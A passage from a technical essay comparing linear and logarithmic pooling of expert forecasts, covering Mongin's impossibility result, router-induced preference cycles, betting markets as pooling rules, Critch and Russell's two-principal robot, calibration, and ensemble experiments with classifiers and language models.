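Interpreting log-probabilities as desires also raises a problem. An expert that only wanted outcomes with high log-probability would always pick its favourite, scoring log 0.799, or −0.22, instead of drawing at random and scoring −0.51. Much of the gain from the logarithmic pool comes from sharpening the distribution, which the expert could do alone by lowering its temperature. Perhaps the expert randomizes because it also values variety. If we add the entropy H(q) to its welfare to account for this, the total becomes −KL(q ‖ pᵢ), which is highest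 at the expert's own policy. The theorem about mutual gains is correct for its measure of welfare, but it is weak evidence that a network's components would be better off under one rule than another.

### Shared values or shared beliefs

In many prediction systems, a designer or user supplies a single set of values and the experts contribute only beliefs. Linear pooling then has the advantage that if every expert ranks one option above another, so does the pool. This holds because expected utility is a weighted sum of probabilities, so an option's expected utility under the linear pool is the weighted average of its expected utilities under the experts' beliefs.

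The logarithmic pool gives no such guarantee. In the running example, a ticket that pays 1 if b occurs is worth 0.30 to both experts. The logarithmic pool values it at 0.38, so the system would pay 0.35 for it, more than it is worth to either expert. The linear pool has an advantage only within a single decision. Its preferences can change over time in a way that makes it certain to lose money, as the bets on the blood test showed.

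The opposite case, in which a group's members share beliefs but not values, has been standard in economics since John Harsanyi studied it in 1955. He proved that if the group maximizes expected utility and is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. With shared beliefs, the choice of pooling rule hardly matters, since linear and logarithmic pools both return the distribution that all members share.

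### When both differ

Problems arise when the experts differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. Suppose the world is in one of two states. Expert 1 gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, and expert 2 gives it 0.1. They can agree to a contest that expert 1 wins in state 1 and expert 2 wins in state 2. For each expert, winning has a utility of 1, losing has a utility of −1.2, and declining the contest has a utility of 0.

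Each expert expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.78 from the contest, so both want it. But their average probability for state 1 is 0.5, under linear or logarithmic pooling, and their average utility is (1 − 1.2)/2 = −0.1 in either state. A system that averages beliefs and utilities rejects what both experts want. Taking only one of the two from a single expert does not help if the system averages the other:

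| Beliefs from | Utilities from | Expected utility of the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Expert 1 | 0.78 |
| Expert 2 | Expert 2 | 0.78 |
| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | −0.98 |
| Average | Expert 1 | −0.10 |
| Expert 1 | Average | −0.10 |

Unequal weights could remove the conflict in this contest, but they would create conflicts with other unanimous preferences. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin proves how general the conflict is. He imagines an insurer who asks a panel to rank insurance policies and wants a ranking that respects the panel's unanimous preferences and maximizes expected utility.

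The core of the argument fits the contest. By Harsanyi's reasoning, such a ranking must value every act at a₁ times expert 1's expected utility plus a₂ times expert 2's, for some fixed weights. Writing u₁ and u₂ for the experts' utilities, an outcome then counts as follows:

- In state 1 it counts for 0.9 a₁u₁ + 0.1 a₂u₂.
- In state 2 it counts for 0.1 a₁u₁ + 0.9 a₂u₂.

A group with one utility function must mix u₁ and u₂ in the same proportions in both states. The proportions are 9a₁ to a₂ in state 1 and a₁ to 9a₂ in state 2, which match only if a₁ or a₂ is zero.

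Mongin concludes that a group of two experts with different beliefs and genuinely different utilities can respect every unanimous strict preference only if one expert dictates both the group's beliefs and its utilities. A slightly stronger condition requires the group also to prefer any option that one expert strictly prefers and no other expert opposes. Even dictatorship fails this condition, because the dictator may be indifferent between two options when the other expert is not. A larger group must adopt one expert's beliefs if the experts' utilities vary enough, and one expert's utilities if their beliefs vary enough.

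Top-one routing can therefore respect unanimity for a fixed input, but only if the system uses both the beliefs and the values of the chosen expert. A system that used the chosen expert's beliefs but averaged the experts' values would reject the contest.

Mongin also considers avoiding the impossibility by letting the value of an outcome depend on the state. The weighted sum above then works unchanged, and with equal weights it accepts the contest at 0.78. But we can no longer infer the group's beliefs from its choices. A group that bets on rain may think rain likely, or it may value money more when it rains. Mongin writes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox." When he added a method for recovering definite probabilities, versions of the impossibility returned.

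### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Another response is to deny that the group should have accepted the contest. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin attacks the Pareto principle, which requires a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences. He argues that a bare preference gives an outside observer no reason to rank one option above another, because it may be a mere taste or may leave out consequences the person never considered. The observer needs the reasons behind the preferences, and if those reasons conflict, Mongin calls the unanimity spurious and denies it any authority. He does not assume that anyone is irrational. Each expert may have a good argument for the contest, but expert 1's relies on state 1 being likely and expert 2's on its being unlikely.

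The point resembles Hill's about Laura and Ray's spurious agreement on 0.09. It removes the argument for dictatorship, but the group then needs some weaker condition to tie its preferences to those of its members.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, accepts this objection and keeps the Pareto principle only for cases in which the members agree on every probability, so that disagreement about facts cannot explain their preferences. He also requires the group's preferences to vary continuously with its members' and the group to revise them by Bayes' rule when everyone learns that some event has occurred. Except when there are exactly two states, only one family of rules satisfies these conditions for members with fixed values. These rules average utilities arithmetically, which is a linear pool, and beliefs geometrically, which is a logarithmic pool.

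His example is a duel. Gentleman 1 values winning at 1 and losing at −5, and gentleman 2 values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Gentleman 1 would win in state 1, where he is stronger. Gentleman 2 would win in state 2, where he is stronger, and in state 3, where he has a better weapon. Their probabilities for the three states are (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and (0.15, 0.15, 0.70), so both expect to gain from fighting. They then learn that gentleman 2 has no better weapon, which rules out state 3. With equal weights, the group's expected utility for the duel changes like this:

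| How the group pools beliefs | Before the news | Planned value if state 3 is false | Actual value after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometrically | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both groups at first refuse a duel that both men want. The group using linear pooling plans to fight if the news comes but refuses when it does, while the group using geometric pooling carries out its plan.

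In 2004 the economists Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed a stronger condition that supports linear pooling of beliefs instead. It requires a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences between options that depend only on events whose probabilities they all agree on. The ticket on b is such an option, and a group that pools logarithmically violates the condition when it buys the ticket for 0.35.

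Dietrich answers that agreed probabilities can rest on conflicting beliefs. In his example, everyone is confident that Brexit harms the British economy, but some think the government's advisers said so and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The answer is convincing for Brexit, but it depends on knowing which beliefs rest on which. Two experts who both give b a probability of 0.3 may have reached that number in the same way and disagree only about a and c, in which case the group has no good reason to overrule them.

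He also plays down the marginalization property. People who start to consider finer possibilities often change their probabilities for the old ones, so revising the list of outcomes would change the group's beliefs even under linear pooling. A trained classifier with a fixed list of classes does not change its probabilities this way, so the argument fits panels of people better than networks.

### A cycle made by the router

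A system's preferences also have to fit together from one choice to the next. Suppose expert 1 ranks three options in the order x, y, z, while expert 2 ranks z first. A router reads the menu and picks an expert to decide:

| Menu | Expert who decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x or y | 1 | x |
| y or z | 1 | y |
| x or z | 2 | z |

Both experts have consistent rankings, but the system prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. It would therefore pay to exchange x for z, z for y and then y for x again. A router that sends each query to one language model could produce such a cycle, because the query usually lists the options and the router may send different pairs of options to different models.

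The cycle occurs only if the router changes experts. If a system always adds the experts' utilities with the same weights and picks the option with the highest total, its choices cannot form a cycle, because they all follow the same totals. A linear pool can produce a cycle even with fixed weights. For example, if three equally weighted experts strongly hold the rankings x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, a lottery over who decides will choose x over y, y over z and z over x about two thirds of the time each.

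Sometimes the menu is a good reason to switch, because it carries information. Let x be a patient's current dose, y a higher dose and z an operation. Surgeons offer the operation only to patients who are fit enough for it, for whom the higher dose is also safe. When the operation is on the menu, the best order might be y, z, x. When the operation is not on the menu, the patient is probably frail, and x is better than y. The system's three choices are then all correct, and they don't conflict because they concern patients in different conditions.

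This suggests a test. If the router switches rankings because of what the menu reveals, it should keep the new ranking for as long as that information holds. Someone who runs the system around the cycle has already offered it the operation, which revealed that the patient is fit, so the system should refuse the last exchange, from y back to x. A router that still makes the exchange is reacting to the wording of the menu rather than to the patient.

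Competence is a weaker defence because, if all three menus concern the same patient, no single ranking agrees with all three choices, even though expert 2 may be the best judge of x against z and expert 1 of the other two pairs. A safer design would route each option, rather than each menu, to the most competent expert for scoring, and then choose the option with the highest score. The choices would follow a single ranking, as long as the experts scored on a common scale and the scores didn't depend on the menu.

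### Markets as pooling rules

Experts with different beliefs can also trade in a betting market. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) shows that the market's prices are pooled probabilities and that the traders' attitudes to risk determine the pooling rule.

For each outcome y, the market sells a ticket that costs c(y) and pays 1 if y occurs. The prices sum to one, since otherwise someone could make a sure profit by buying or selling a complete set. A trader with wealth Wᵢ chooses how much wealth, Wᵢ(y), to have if y occurs, subject to the budget Σ c(y) Wᵢ(y) = Wᵢ. Trading only moves money between the traders, so their final wealth adds up to the same total whatever the outcome.

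Suppose first that each trader maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth. At the best plan, the last unit of money spent on each ticket must bring the same gain, so pᵢ(y)/Wᵢ(y) is proportional to c(y). With the budget, this gives:

Wᵢ(y) = Wᵢ pᵢ(y) / c(y)

Each trader therefore divides his or her wealth among the tickets in proportion to the probabilities. Adding up over the traders and setting the sum equal to total wealth gives the price:

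c(y) = Σ Wᵢ pᵢ(y) / Σ Wᵢ

This is the linear pool, with each trader weighted by their share of the wealth. When all traders have equal wealth, it is the plain average. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates this known result for bets on two outcomes.

Now let each trader have the utility −exp(−W), under which losses hurt increasingly and further gains matter less and less. The condition for the best plan becomes that pᵢ(y) exp(−Wᵢ(y)) is proportional to c(y), or:

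Wᵢ(y) = log pᵢ(y) − log c(y) + constant

When we sum this over n traders, the left side must again be the same for every outcome, so log c(y) is the average of the traders' log-probabilities plus a constant. The price is therefore the equally weighted logarithmic pool. Wealth does not affect it, because traders with this utility make the same bets regardless of their wealth. Storkey adds that a mix of trader types would produce prices between the two pools.

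The market also explains the logarithmic pool's high price for b. In the running example, the ticket on b costs 0.38, although both traders give b a probability of 0.30. Once they have bet, trader 1 is 0.90 richer if a occurs and 0.90 poorer if c occurs, trader 2 is in the reverse position, and neither gains or loses if b occurs. Trader 1 multiplies each probability by the value of extra money in that case, which gives 0.245 for a, 0.300 for b and 0.245 for c. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the market prices. Trader 1 thinks a is likely and will already be richer if it occurs, so a ticket on b is worth more to trader 1 than its probability suggests. The price of 0.38 is therefore reasonable, even though neither trader believes that b has that probability.

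### Wealth that follows Bayes' rule

When outcome y occurs, a trader with logarithmic utility ends up with Wᵢ pᵢ(y)/c(y). This is Bayes' rule, with the trader's share of the wealth as the prior weight, pᵢ(y) as the likelihood, and the price c(y) as the pool's probability of y. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) derives this for two outcomes, where "Kelly bettors" are people who bet to maximize expected log wealth. If both traders in the running example start with 1 and a occurs, trader 1 ends up with 0.6/0.35 = 1.71 and trader 2 with 0.29. Their shares are 6/7 and 1/7, the same as the experts' responsibilities after outcome a.

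The market also updates correctly on partial evidence, even without a separate bet on it. After the positive blood test, the Bayesian prices would be (0.68, 0.15, 0.17). At those prices trader 1's tickets are worth 1.37 and trader 2's are worth 0.63, so their shares of the wealth are 0.683 and 0.317. These shares equal the Bayes-updated weights that repair the linear pool. Each trader already owns the best set of tickets for the new beliefs and prices, so the prices can move without any trades.

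Exponential traders also win and lose money, but their wealth doesn't affect their prices, so a trader who predicted the outcome has no more influence in the next round. The two markets differ in the same way as the two sides of the dispute about Lindley's objection, since logarithmic traders' weights shift toward the better forecaster while exponential traders' weights stay fixed.

### One agent for two principals

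A system that acts for people with different beliefs can build the same kind of bet into its policy. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Both value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and neither cares about the cake's colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

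If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, but a robot that sees the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot carry it out. With equal weights, it would always split the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. With very unequal weights, it would give the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

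Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other, only if it chooses each action to maximize:

w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o]

Here o is everything the robot has observed, and P₁ and E₁ are Alice's probability and expected value. The robot judges Alice's interests by Alice's beliefs and Bob's by Bob's, without pooling their beliefs. It also multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to the observations. After the robot sees a red cake, equal weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the formula gives 27 for handing the cake to Alice, 20 for splitting it and 3 for handing it to Bob. Working alone, Critch (2017) had derived this rule earlier the same year in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. If Alice and Bob share their beliefs, the weights never change and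 the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

The robot's weights follow the same arithmetic as the wealth of logarithmic traders and the Bayes-updated weights of a gate. But the gate gives expert 1 more weight because the evidence suggests that its model is right, while the robot favours Alice because she has won a bet.

The rule avoids Mongin's impossibility the same way his own escape does, by making utility depend on a hidden state. Critch and Russell show that the robot acts like a single Bayesian who is unsure whether it lives in Alice's world, with Alice's values, or in Bob's world, with Bob's. The robot keeps to its plans and respects unanimous preferences, so it would accept the contest, which Alice and Bob both prefer.

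Mongin's charge applies fully here. The bet lowers the total from 40 to 30 whatever the colour, so an observer with any single opinion about the cake would expect Alice and Bob to lose overall. Each prefers the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and are thinking of companies or countries that might otherwise build rival systems. Such parties can refuse to take part, so they may accept an offer of 27 but reject one of 20. The arrangement may not last, though. After three such observations in Alice's favour, her weight would be 729 times Bob's, and Critch and Russell note that the bargain works only if the loser still honours it.

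The case for settling bets is much weaker when one designer combines several networks, because the networks have nothing to bargain over and cannot leave, and the designer usually has one set of values. The networks can still disagree about facts. When they do, the designer should shift weight towards the network that predicts better because its forecasts are more likely to be right, not because it has earned more influence.

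## Which rule predicts better

A system can be coherent and still predict badly. A system whose router always chose expert 1, with its forecast of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), would pass the updating and merging tests even if c were the usual outcome. Accuracy has to be compared on actual outcomes, usually by log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

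### A family that includes both averages

Razafindralambo and colleagues compare pooling rules by placing them in one family, the power means. With n equally weighted experts, the power mean of order r is:

Mᵣ(y) = [(p₁(y)^r + … + pₙ(y)^r) / n]^(1/r)

Dividing by Z, the sum of Mᵣ(y) over all outcomes, turns it into a distribution. Order 1 is the linear pool. As r approaches zero, the formula approaches the geometric average, so order 0 is the logarithmic pool. Very low orders approach the minimum of the experts' probabilities, and very high orders approach the maximum. For the two experts in the running example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the family gives these pools:

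| Order | Rule | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | (0.27, 0.47, 0.27) |
| 0 | Logarithmic pool | (0.31, 0.38, 0.31) |
| 1/2 | | (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) |
| 1 | Linear pool | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) |
| ∞ | Maximum | (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) |

For orders from 0 to 1, the pool's log-likelihood is at least the average of the experts' log-likelihoods, whatever the outcome. The proof has two steps. First, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so for r above zero:

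log Mᵣ(y) = (1/r) log[average of pᵢ(y)^r] ≥ average of log pᵢ(y)

At order 0 the two sides are equal. Power means increase with their order, so for r up to 1, Mᵣ(y) is at most the arithmetic average. The arithmetic averages sum to one over the outcomes, so Z is at most one, and dividing by it cannot lower any probability.

The linear pool's whole gain comes from the first step, and the logarithmic pool's comes from the second, which is Hinton's guarantee. The proof also works for unequal weights, so the guarantee covers soft gating too, with the experts' average weighted by the gate.

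### Where the guarantee fails

The running example shows both ways the guarantee can fail. The experts' average log-likelihood is log 0.245 if a or c occurs and log 0.30 if b occurs. The minimum rule assigns only 0.20 to outcome a, and the maximum rule assigns only 0.20 to outcome b, so each scores below the experts' average when that outcome occurs.

Pooling with a power mean of any order above 1 gives b a probability below 0.30, even though both experts gave it 0.30. The power mean for b is 0.30 before normalization, but the power means of all the outcomes sum to more than one when the experts disagree on any of them, so normalizing lowers b's probability.

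Orders below 0 fail when the experts disagree strongly. In the earlier temperature example, the experts' densities are bell curves with variance one, centred at 9 and 13. If the temperature turns out to be 13, their geometric average is 0.0073, while the minimum rule gives 0.0029 after normalization. Razafindralambo and colleagues use pairs of bell curves like these to show that no order outside the range from 0 to 1 has the guarantee.

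The guarantee is modest because it compares the pool with the average expert, not the best one. If outcome a occurs, expert 1 alone scores −0.51, while even the maximum rule scores only −0.92.

### What a top-one router has to know

Top-one routing gets the same score as the expert it chooses. If a occurs and the router has picked expert 2, the log-likelihood is −2.30, well below the two experts' average of −1.41. If it has picked expert 1, the log-likelihood is −0.51, higher than that of any pool in the table.

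Suppose that b never occurs, so that one of the two experts always has the better forecast. The equally weighted linear pool then scores −1.05 every time. A router that picks the better expert with probability q averages −0.51q − 2.30(1 − q), so it beats the pool only if q is above about 0.70.

Even with a router that is right 70% of the time, the system would score better by weighting both experts than by using only the favoured one. With a weight of 0.7 on the favoured expert and 0.3 on the other, it would score −0.97 on average. Top-one routing avoids running the second expert, but it discards the router's uncertainty.

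### Ten networks with equal weights

Razafindralambo and colleagues tested the family on ensembles of ten networks. The networks in each ensemble had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting values and the sequence of training examples. The researchers trained five such ensembles for each task and measured the log-likelihood on test data for a wide range of orders.

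| Data set | Task | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Recognize 100 kinds of object in small photographs | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| DermaMNIST | Tell apart seven kinds of skin lesion | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| IMDb | Tell positive film reviews from negative ones | 0.6 to 1 |

Every order from 0 to 1 beat the individual networks on all three tasks, but neither classical rule was best on all three. On CIFAR-100 the best order was outside the guaranteed range. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that no guarantee holds there but still allows good results in particular cases. The linear pool looked weaker on the skin lesions, where about two thirds of the images show ordinary moles and some classes make up only 1% to 5%. Razafindralambo and colleagues connect this with a 2023 comparison by Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham, which found that averaging logits gave better accuracy on data with many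 rare classes.

The minimum rule did worse than the individual networks, especially on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes for them to disagree about. The maximum rule could also be made the worst by copying one trained network and adding a little noise to every logit except that of the correct class. The copies then nearly agreed on the right answer and differed on the rest, which is the situation in which orders above 1 lose the guarantee. The best order therefore depends on where the experts disagree, and a developer would have to find it on held-out data.

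### Why averages of calibrated experts are underconfident

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated unless one forecast has all the weight.

Suppose that half of all patients have a disease, and two doctors each run a different test. Each test gives the right result 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the other's. A doctor who sees a positive result reports 0.8, and one who sees a negative result reports 0.2. Both doctors are calibrated. When both report 0.8, the linear pool is also 0.8, but the disease is present in 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, of these cases. When both report 0.2, the pool is 0.2, but the disease is present in only 6% of cases.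 The pool is underconfident because each doctor's report reflects only one test, and averaging the reports doesn't combine the evidence from both.

The pool is still more accurate than either doctor. Its average log-likelihood is −0.43, compared with −0.50 for one doctor alone and −0.37 for the ideal forecast. A system can gain accuracy while losing calibration, or the reverse. Ranjan and Gneiting correct the pooled probability by passing it through a fitted curve, which here would move it from 0.8 to 0.94.

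Gneiting and Ranjan (*Combining Predictive Distributions*, 2011) extend the result to forecasts of any number, such as a temperature. They record the probability each forecast gave to values up to the one that occurred. If an expert is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The linear pool's probability is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. When calibrated experts give different probabilities, the average has a variance below 1/12, so the pool's probabilities cluster around the middle. Outcomes fall in the tails of the pool's forecasts too rarely, so the forecasts are too wide.

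The same effect helps when the experts are overconfident, because it widens forecasts that are too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools have done so well in practice. But if all the experts' forecasts are already too wide, no choice of weights can correct the pooled forecast.

This argument requires fixed weights. Top-one routing stays calibrated as long as each expert is calibrated on the inputs routed to it. Each of the system's 80% forecasts comes from a single expert, and each expert's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time on the inputs it receives, so the system's do too.

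### When the logarithmic pool is overconfident

In the example of the two tests, the logarithmic pool gives the same figures as the linear pool, so it is underconfident too. In other cases it can be overconfident.

The logarithmic pool can be overconfident when experts agree on the favourite but disagree about the other outcomes. In the previous section's example, two such experts both gave the favourite a probability of 0.799, and the logarithmic pool raised it to 0.966. If the favourite occurs in about 80% of such cases, as both experts predict, the logarithmic pool is badly overconfident, while the linear pool, which keeps the probability at 0.799, is right.

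The linear pool can also predict better when the experts are overconfident. Suppose that in the temperature example each expert is right only half the time, so the temperature comes from one bell curve or the other with equal probability. It then falls outside 9 to 13 about half the time. The linear pool gives this the correct probability, while the logarithmic pool, which has a single peak at 11, gives it less than 5%.

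As with updating, the better rule depends on why the experts disagree. Averaging their probabilities works better when only one expert has the right model, and multiplying them works better when the experts have separate evidence.

### Markets between the two rules

The betting markets of the previous section gave either a linear or a logarithmic pool, depending on the traders' attitude to risk. Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, tested traders in between, whose utility has a parameter η that increases with risk aversion. At η = 1, utility is logarithmic and the price is the linear pool. If all traders share a higher η, the price is a power mean of order 1/η, so η = 2 gives order 1/2. The weights depend on each trader's wealth and on how closely the trader's beliefs match the market's, so this is not quite the family in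 the table above.

The traders in the main comparison were 20 decision trees from a random forest, a method that averages many trees. Each trader had its own random η, always above 1 and averaging 4, so the market leaned towards logarithmic pooling. The researchers repeated each test 30 times on small public data sets such as sonar readings and printed letters. In every case, the mixed market predicted better by a statistically significant margin than the logarithmic-utility market with the same trees.

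Both markets also learned their weights by letting traders gain or lose wealth on the training data. On the letters, changing the utility improved the log-likelihood more than adapting the weights did. Storkey and colleagues point out that the trees were about equally good, and that learned weights help more when some experts are poor. The advantage over the linear pool fits the calibration results, because an average of many different trees may well be underconfident. The experiment did not test that explanation.

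A trader's wealth was the same for every input, so this did not test gating. For future work, the researchers suggested having traders learn which situations they do well in and bet more in those, which would make the market resemble a mixture of experts.

### Language models with equal weights

Most methods for combining language models average their next-token probabilities. *When to Ensemble* (2025) points out that if the models split words into tokens differently, averaging may scatter the probability of one word over several tokens, so that no token reaches 0.5. One of the two ways the paper tries to sharpen the result is the geometric average, because it lowers the probability of any token that at least one model rates as unlikely.

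*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the minimum, logarithmic, linear and maximum rules on five tasks, including school mathematics, database queries and word sorting. Each rule combined either two models or two prompts for the same model, mostly with equal weights. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. The minimum and logarithmic rules generally beat the better of the two models or prompts, except on a multiple-choice exam, and the minimum rule did best overall.

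The measure that Chan and colleagues used partly guaranteed the linear pool's defeat. They measured expected accuracy, the total probability that a system gives to correct answers. A linear pool's expected accuracy is the weighted average of its components' accuracies, so it can never exceed that of the better component. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that expert 1 gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.4 on another, while expert 2 does the reverse. Each expert has an expected accuracy of 65%, as does their linear pool, while their logarithmic pool reaches 71%. But if the system always gives the more probable answer, each expert alone gets one question right and each pool gets both right. The results therefore favour logarithmic pooling for systems that draw their answers at random, but are weaker evidence about systems that pick the most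 probable answer.

The choice of measure also helps explain why the minimum did best here and so badly in the ten-network experiments. Log-likelihood has no lower limit, so one near-zero probability for the correct answer can greatly lower the average. Expected accuracy can lose at most one point per question, so a rule that usually puts more probability on the correct answer can still score well if it is occasionally very wrong.

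Chan and colleagues also pooled whole texts, not single tokens. Exact pooling would require a sum over every possible text, so their method approximates it by extending several candidate texts at once and repeatedly copying the more promising ones. They combined two prompts to the small model GPT-2, one asking for a favourite physicist and the other for a favourite author. Token-by-token multiplication favoured bland continuations such as "a great guy", because each word was acceptable under both prompts. Whole-text multiplication favoured completions such as "Carl Sagan". Across 200 completions, the whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those from a prompt that asked for someone who was both, against 0.09 for the token-by-token scores. A poor result from averaging logits at each token may therefore be due to pooling token by token and not to the logarithmic pool itself.

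*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison by combining networks that each receive only one of several kinds of input. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size, and averaging probabilities gave the lowest. Calibrating the networks before averaging their probabilities narrowed the gap, so part of it came from miscalibration. The rest may come from the networks having separate evidence, for which multiplying probabilities is the natural rule. The logarithmic pool and the full product rank the classes in the same order, so they perform equally well when only the top class counts.

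### Tests in which a gate sets the weights

All the ensembles above use weights that don't depend on the input, and most weight the experts equally. They can show how a rule behaves when every expert attempts the whole task, but the experts in a gated system specialize. Much of their disagreement comes from experts working outside their specialty, whose predictions the gate should discount.

When the gate is confident, the choice of rule matters little. With a weight of 0.9 on expert 1, as in an earlier example, the linear and logarithmic pools give outcome a almost the same probability (0.55 and 0.54). With that weight on expert 2 instead, they give it only 0.15 and 0.13. If a occurs, giving the most weight to the wrong expert therefore worsens the prediction far more than choosing the wrong rule does.

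Ajirak, Waxman and colleagues (2024) tested both rules with input-dependent weights in *Fusion of Gaussian Processes Predictions with Monte Carlo Sampling*. A Gaussian process is a model that predicts a bell curve at each input, usually a wider one where it has seen little data. Additional Gaussian processes set the weights from the input, as a gate does. The researchers randomly split 1,000 artificial data points into 800 for training and 200 for testing, and averaged the log-likelihood over five such splits.

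The better rule depended on how the experts were trained. When the experts were trained first and then kept fixed while the weights were learned, the product predicted better than the mixture for every number of experts tested. When the experts and weights were trained together, the two rules did about equally well with two experts, and the mixture did better with more. Both rules predicted better with joint training than with separate training.

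The data came from a mixture with input-dependent weights, which favours the mixture and makes the product's win with fixed experts more impressive. But the product was also more flexible, because its exponents could sum to any positive number while the mixture's weights had to sum to one. It could therefore sharpen or widen its forecast at each input, which Ajirak and colleagues think is the likely reason for its advantage. This freedom matters less when experts train together with the weights, because they can then adjust their own widths. Testing a product whose exponents sum to one would separate the effect of multiplying from the effect of the extra freedom.
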